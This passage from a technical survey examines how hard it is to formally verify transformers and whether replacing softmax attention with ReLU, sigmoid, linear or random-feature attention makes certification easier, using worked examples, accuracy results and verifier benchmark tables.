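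The tie-breaking rule also affects the difficulty. If every layer looks only at earlier positions and picks the rightmost tied key, the non-emptiness problem is still EXPSPACE-hard. If every layer picks the leftmost instead, the problem is in NEXP, which is contained in EXPSPACE and widely believed to be smaller. Rightmost selection can find the most recent matching symbol, which the counter needs.

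Verification can be harder for average-hard and softmax attention. Bergsträßer and colleagues cite a 2026 result that it is undecidable for both, even without position encodings, if the number of bits is unbounded. Sälzer and colleagues showed, in the work described earlier, that it is decidable but still hard with a fixed number of bits.

Limiting the input length removes much of this difficulty in theory. If a system accepts at most 1,000 words, any counterexample is also at most that long, and running the hard-attention transformer on it quickly confirms the violation. The problem is then in NP, like ReLU verification, although solving it may still take too long for a large model.

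These results describe the worst case, and a trained model may never contain a counter like the one in the proof. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for classes of transformers that cannot encode large counters, since such transformers may be easier to verify. They describe practical verification of transformers as still largely out of reach and propose applying established techniques from software and hardware verification.

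## Replacing softmax with ReLU, sigmoid or linear attention

Sparsemax and hard attention set each key's weight by comparing its score with the other scores, while ReLU and sigmoid attention use only the key's own score. Linear attention uses the product of query and key as the weight, sometimes transforming both first. These replacements change only the softmax, so attention still multiplies queries by keys and weights by values.

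For a query q and n keys with scores sⱼ, the weights are:

| Attention | Weight of position j | What the verifier handles instead of softmax |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, sⱼ) / n | One ReLU per score, which has an exact encoding |
| Sigmoid | 1 / (1 + exp(−(sⱼ + b))) | One curve per score |
| Linear, without division | sⱼ | Nothing |
| Linear, with division | wⱼ / (w₁ + … + wₙ), where wⱼ = φ(q) · φ(kⱼ) | The function φ and a division |
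| Random features | The same, with exponentials inside φ | Exponentials of queries and keys, and a division |

Here b is a constant, and φ turns a query or key into a list of numbers called features.

### ReLU attention

Wortsman, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Replacing softmax with ReLU in Vision Transformers*, studied the version in the table. Because n is fixed for a given input length, dividing by it is multiplication by a constant. The exact ReLU encoding from the first section applies to each score, with a yes/no variable for every score that could have either sign. As with sparsemax, a MILP can encode the whole head if the query and the values are fixed; otherwise the head needs an MIQCP.

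In ReLU attention, a key with a negative score adds nothing to the output. *HSR-Enhanced Sparse Attention Acceleration* (2024) skips these keys to save time without changing the result. A verifier can also skip a key, along with its products of weight and value, if it proves that the key's score is never positive on the input set.

With ReLU attention, bounding each weight separately loses no precision when the values are fixed. In the earlier example with values of 1, 0 and −1 and scores between 0 and 1, each ReLU weight lies between 0 and 1/3. The lower bound on a₁ − a₃ is therefore −1/3, and the scores (0, 0, 1) reach it. For softmax, separate intervals gave −0.421 when the true minimum was −0.364. But the sorting method in *Vertex-Softmax* already finds that minimum exactly, so ReLU attention saves only the sorting step compared with the best softmax method.

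Verifying ReLU attention also loses precision in the products of weights and values. In the earlier fixed-query example, one position has score 0 and value 0, and the other has score t and value 4 − 2t, with t between −1 and 1. ReLU attention outputs max(0, t) × (2 − t), which is at most 1, but multiplying the largest weight, 1/2, by the largest value, 6, gives a bound of 3. For softmax, the true maximum was 2 and the corresponding bound was 4.39.

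When the query is fixed, the exact maximum is somewhat easier to find than for softmax. The output is a sum with one term per position, so the verifier can maximize each term separately and add the results. The softmax method had to repeat this for a series of trial values λ because of softmax's denominator.

### Weights that do not sum to one

Suppose a head attends to two positions whose values are both 5, and their scores, s₁ and s₂, can each lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Softmax attention returns 5 for any scores, while ReLU attention returns 5 × (s₁ + s₂)/2, which can be anything from 0 to 5.

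| Attention | Lowest output | Highest output |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 5 | 5 |
| ReLU | 0 | 5 |
| Sigmoid, b = −ln 2 | 3.33 | 5.76 |
| Linear, without division | 0 | 10 |
| Linear, with division (wⱼ between 0 and 1) | 5 | 5, but undefined if both wⱼ are 0 |

The wider ranges come from the heads' actual behaviour, not from loose bounds. The softmax head meets a requirement that the output stay above 4, but the ReLU head does not.

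A ReLU head's output can also lie far outside the range of its values. If both scores could reach 10, the output could reach 50. In a deep network, the next layer computes its queries and keys from these outputs, and wider ranges make the query-key products harder to bound. Replacing softmax can therefore make one step easier to verify but later steps harder.

### Sigmoid attention

The constant b keeps the total weight at a reasonable size. If all n scores are 0, setting b = −ln n gives each a weight of 1/(n + 1), so the total is just under 1. With b = 0, each weight would be 1/2, and the total for 100 positions would be 50.

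Like softmax, the sigmoid has no exact piecewise-linear encoding, but it is easier to relax because each attention weight depends on a single score. The verifier can bound each weight with two lines, instead of two planes that depend on all n scores.

Ramapuram, Danieli and colleagues (2024), in *Theory, Analysis, and Best Practices for Sigmoid Self-Attention*, prove that transformers have better regularity, or smoothness, with sigmoid attention than with softmax. This may allow tighter certificates, but they did not measure any.

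Lipschitz constants also seem to favor sigmoid, although the constant for sigmoid describes one weight and the constant for softmax describes all the weights together. *LipsFormer* (2023) lists constants of 1/4 for sigmoid and 1 for ReLU, while softmax has a constant of 1/2. Nair checked the softmax constant on attention scores from vision transformers with up to 632 million parameters, and no measured value exceeded 1/2.

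Adding up the weights can reverse the comparison. Suppose 100 positions all have a score of about 4.6 and b is −ln 100, so every weight is about 1/2. Raising each score by 0.1 raises the total weight by about 2.5. If every value is 10, the output rises by about 25, while a softmax head's output would not change. At scores near 0, the same change raises the total weight by only about 0.1. The total weight in sigmoid attention is therefore less sensitive when most scores are low, but a verifier would have to prove that they stay low to rely on this.

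### Linear attention without division

The simplest linear attention uses the score itself as the weight. *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness* (2025) studies a version that divides by a constant instead of the varying sum used in softmax. Each term in the output is (q · kⱼ)vⱼ, up to that constant. The query, key and value are linear functions of the input, so the output is a cubic polynomial, or a quadratic one if the query is fixed.

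Removing the softmax also makes it possible to multiply in a different order. Instead of computing a score for every pair of positions, a program can first add up the products of values and keys:

M = v₁k₁ᵀ + … + vₙkₙᵀ

The output for a query q is then Mq. Wortsman and colleagues note that, with keys and values of length d, this makes the amount of computation proportional to d²n instead of dn².

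A verifier can use the same order to reduce the number of products it must bound, but only for long inputs. In the four-head text classifiers described earlier, with 32 words and d = 64, the number of products per layer would double from 524,288 to 1,048,576. With 1,024 tokens, it would fall by a factor of 16.

Stacking layers raises the degree of the polynomial. Two cubic layers give degree 9 and three give degree 27, even before counting the feed-forward layers. Some newer forms of linear attention have a higher degree within a single layer. DeltaNet, for example, processes one token at a time and updates the matrix M with a step size β:

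M ← M − β(Mk − v)kᵀ

The update corrects the value M returns for the new key. It multiplies the old M by two copies of that key, so the polynomial degree rises with every token.

*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how degree affects the verification of polynomial networks. It tests α,β-CROWN, with a 300-second limit, on networks with 100 inputs and one hidden layer of 100 units, each of which raises a weighted sum to a fixed power. Each test input lies close to the decision boundary.

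| Degree | Proved, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| 2 to 16 | 5 |
| 18 | 4 |
| 20 | 3 |
| 22 | 2 |

At degree 10, the number of proofs also fell from five to one when the gap between the perturbation box and a known boundary point shrank from 0.005 to 0.0001. These networks raise one sum to a power, while attention multiplies different sums together, so a verifier may start to fail at quite a different degree for attention.

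Removing the exponential also has a theoretical advantage. Tarski proved that an algorithm can decide every statement about the real numbers built from addition and multiplication alone. For a fixed input length, queries about a transformer with ReLU or linear attention are statements of this kind, and therefore decidable, provided the rest of the network has no exponentials either. For softmax, decidability depends on Tarski's open problem of whether such an algorithm still exists when statements can also include the exponential function. Even without exponentials, the known general algorithms are much too slow for networks of any useful size.

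### Linear attention with division

Dividing by the total weight restores the weighted average, as long as the features are never negative and the total is positive. For example, if two values are both 5, the output is then 5. The output is a ratio of polynomials if φ is a polynomial, or a ratio of piecewise polynomials if φ is ReLU.

When the total weight is near zero, a tiny change in the weights can move the output across its full range. Suppose the output is the weighted average of 0 and 10, with weights w₁ and w₂ that can each lie between 0 and 0.001. The weights (0.001, 0) give an output of 0, and (0, 0.001) give 10. If w₁ and w₂ both lie between 0.5 and 1.5 instead, the output stays between 2.5 and 7.5.

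With ReLU features, the weights wⱼ = φ(q) · φ(kⱼ) can all be zero, which makes their total zero. Adding a small constant c > 0 to each feature prevents this. With m features per vector and n positions, each wⱼ is then at least mc², and their total is at least nmc². For 32 positions, 64 features and c = 0.1, the total is at least 20.48. But a larger c makes the weights more equal, which makes it harder for the head to focus on one position. Another common feature function, z + 1 for positive z and exp(z) otherwise, is always positive but brings back an exponential.

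The division is no easier to handle than the one in softmax, and the bounds that Shi and colleagues use there would work here too. The exact method in *Vertex-Softmax* also carries over, because its proof requires only that each unnormalized weight lie in a known positive interval. Given such intervals and fixed values, a verifier can find the exact worst case by sorting, as it can for softmax. Any advantage over softmax must come from tighter intervals for the products φ(q) · φ(kⱼ) than for the exponentials of scores.

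### Random features

Performer, a transformer design from 2020, uses linear attention to approximate softmax. First divide q and k by the fourth root of their length, so that q · k equals the score. If r is a random vector whose entries are independent and follow the standard normal distribution, then the average of exp(r · u) is exp(|u|²/2) for any fixed vector u. Setting u = q + k and using |q + k|² = |q|² + |k|² + 2q · k gives

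exp(q · k) = the average of exp(r · q − |q|²/2) × exp(r · k − |k|²/2)

The first factor depends only on the query and the second only on the key. Performer draws m random vectors and computes one feature from each, so φ(q) · φ(k) is the mean of m such products. All the features are positive, so the output remains a weighted average.

With few draws, the estimate can be poor. If q and k are both the scalar 1, the true value is e, about 2.72, but a single draw of r = 0 gives 0.37 and r = 2 gives 20.1.

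The Performer does little to make verification easier because it still computes exponentials, one per random feature for each query and each key. With 256 features, a head reading 1,024 positions needs 524,288 exponentials, compared with 1,048,576 for softmax. At 32 positions it needs 16,384, compared with 1,024 for softmax. The squared lengths of the queries and keys, which appear inside the exponentials, add more nonlinear terms. A proof also covers only a Performer with the particular random vectors it uses.

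### The products still determine the hardest part

Verification remains NP-hard under all of these replacements when the query and key both vary within boxes. The reduction from maximum cut only requires the output to increase with the score when the score is positive, which also holds for ReLU, sigmoid and unnormalized linear attention.

These replacements do not remove the unbounded sensitivity either. In the earlier three-position example with inputs x, r and −r, linear attention with scores divided by 3 outputs x(x² + 2r²)/3 at the first position. For small x, this is about 2r²x/3, compared with (2r²/3 + 1/3)x for softmax, so replacing softmax barely changes the sensitivity when r is large.

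*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of networks designed for certification, concludes that making attention Lipschitz requires avoiding the product of query and key. One proposal scores each pair by the negative squared distance between query and key, but its Lipschitz bound gets worse as the sequence grows. *LipsFormer* uses a scaled cosine similarity and replaces layer normalization. According to the survey, no transformer has yet been certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and these designs are better suited to stabilizing training than to certification.

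### Accuracy with ReLU and sigmoid

Earlier attempts to replace softmax with ReLU in attention lowered accuracy. Wortsman and colleagues found that dividing the ReLU output by the sequence length largely solves this for vision transformers. They trained small to large models on ImageNet-21k, a collection of photographs in about 21,000 classes, and ReLU attention approached or matched the accuracy of softmax attention for the same amount of computation.

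They also tried six other functions, including the sigmoid, and multiplied each by n^(−α) for several values of α between 0 and 1. The best results usually came with α close to 1, where no function was clearly best. Removing the function, which leaves linear attention, reduced accuracy. They chose dividing by n so that the average weight would start at about 1/n, as it does under softmax, but say they are unsure why it improves performance.

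*Interpret Vision Transformers as ConvNets with Dynamic Convolutions* (2023) reports similar results for DeiT-S, a small vision transformer. In four settings, the accuracy of ReLU with constant scaling ranged from 0.5 percentage points below softmax to 0.1 points above it.

Some models without softmax need another kind of normalization to train. *SimA* (2022) normalizes the queries and keys before multiplying them, and none of several training runs converged without this step. This normalization matters for verification because it divides by a sum that varies with the input. A DeiT-S version with only ReLU activations used no exponentials when making predictions and reached 79.6% accuracy, 0.2 points below the version with a curved activation.

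Sigmoid attention has been tried more widely. Ramapuram and colleagues report that it matches softmax on language, vision and speech when properly normalized, which earlier attempts had not fully achieved. They found that preventing very large attention outputs at the start of training was crucial. Their implementation also ran 17% faster than FlashAttention-2 on Nvidia H100 GPUs.

### Linear attention and recall

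Linear attention is less accurate than softmax attention when a model has to find one particular item in a long text, because the matrix M has a fixed size however many keys and values it stores. If each key has 64 entries, at most 64 keys can be perpendicular to each other, and any others interfere.

Suppose M stores the keys (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) with values 1, 0 and 10. A query of (1, 0) should return the first value, but Mq is 1 + 0.6 × 10 = 7 because the third key overlaps with the query. Softmax can suppress this interference if the model makes the scores larger. Multiplying them by 10 gives scores of 10, 0 and 6, and softmax attention then outputs about 1.16.

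Theory and experiments on artificial tasks show the same weakness, but only when one position matters. *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention* (2025) analyses a task in which a single position determines the answer. As the sequence grows, the error of linear attention approaches that of a model that ignores its input, while softmax can predict perfectly at any length. However, *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) reports that linear attention consistently did better on prompts of random Gaussian numbers. The gap narrowed as the prompts got longer, because softmax attention then behaves more like linear attention with division. A verifier cannot replace one with the other on this basis, because the similarity concerns typical random inputs and a proof must also cover unusual ones.

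Many recent language models are hybrids, in which most layers use linear attention and a few use softmax. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) compared different proportions of the two and found that they hardly affected general language modelling performance. On RULER, a test of finding and using information in long texts, models with only linear attention scored between about 0.1 and 0.35, compared with about 0.42 for full softmax attention. With one softmax layer for every three linear ones, most designs came close to the full softmax score or exceeded it.

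*Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* (2026) likewise says that long-range recall depends disproportionately on the softmax layers, and that most other layers can use recurrent mechanisms, which update a fixed-size memory, with little loss. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) finds that the linear layers still contribute to recall by building the query that the softmax layers use to look up information.

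A verifier therefore still has to handle softmax in a hybrid model. A 48-layer model with three linear layers for every softmax layer has 12 softmax layers, and the model relies heavily on them when the property depends on recall. Since the linear layers produce the queries, any looseness in their bounds widens the score intervals that enter softmax.

### Tests with verifiers

No published experiment seems to compare certified rates for the same model trained with softmax attention and with ReLU, sigmoid or linear attention. No one seems to have published a verification of a trained model with ReLU or sigmoid attention either. The advantages for verification are inferred from the formulas, while the accuracy and speed results above were measured.

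Troxell and colleagues come closest to a comparison, running five verifiers on attention networks they constructed to be robust. In the linear attention networks, one key for each query always has at least ρ times the combined weight of all the others, so its share of the total is at least ρ/(1 + ρ). For ρ = 9, that is 90%, which keeps the output close to that key's value. They made the class margin larger than any change the perturbation could cause. For softmax, they combined a fixed order of scores with a similar limit on how far the output can move.

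| | Linear attention with division | Softmax attention |
|---|---|---|
| Positions | 2 to 6 | 2 to 32 |
| Perturbation | 0.02 to 0.08 | 0.0005 to 0.01 |
| Classes | 10 | 50 |
| α,β-CROWN | 18 of 18, 95.6 s | 17 of 17, 137.8 s |
| NeuralSAT | 18 of 18, 69.7 s | 17 of 17, 140.1 s |
| PyRAT | Not supported | 17 of 17, 6.1 s |
| Marabou and nnenum | Not supported | Not supported |

These average times per problem do not show that linear attention is faster to verify, because the softmax problems had longer sequences and more classes, while the linear ones had larger perturbations. Every verifier solved all the problems for each type of attention it supported, so the test can't reveal differences in certified rate. It does show a practical disadvantage of unusual attention functions, since PyRAT could verify the softmax networks but not the linear ones.

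Another recent result suggests that exact encodings may not be the best way to verify larger models. In *Certified Mechanistic Edits*, Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha (2026) prove that disabling part of a network removes one skill and preserves another for every input in a region. Their exact solver handled only piecewise-linear models, the largest being a small transformer with threshold gates. With bound propagation, they could verify a standard transformer with softmax and layer normalization, and perturb about nine times as many input dimensions. The two methods certified the same radius where both applied. Because the model and the method changed together, the result does not isolate the effect of softmax.
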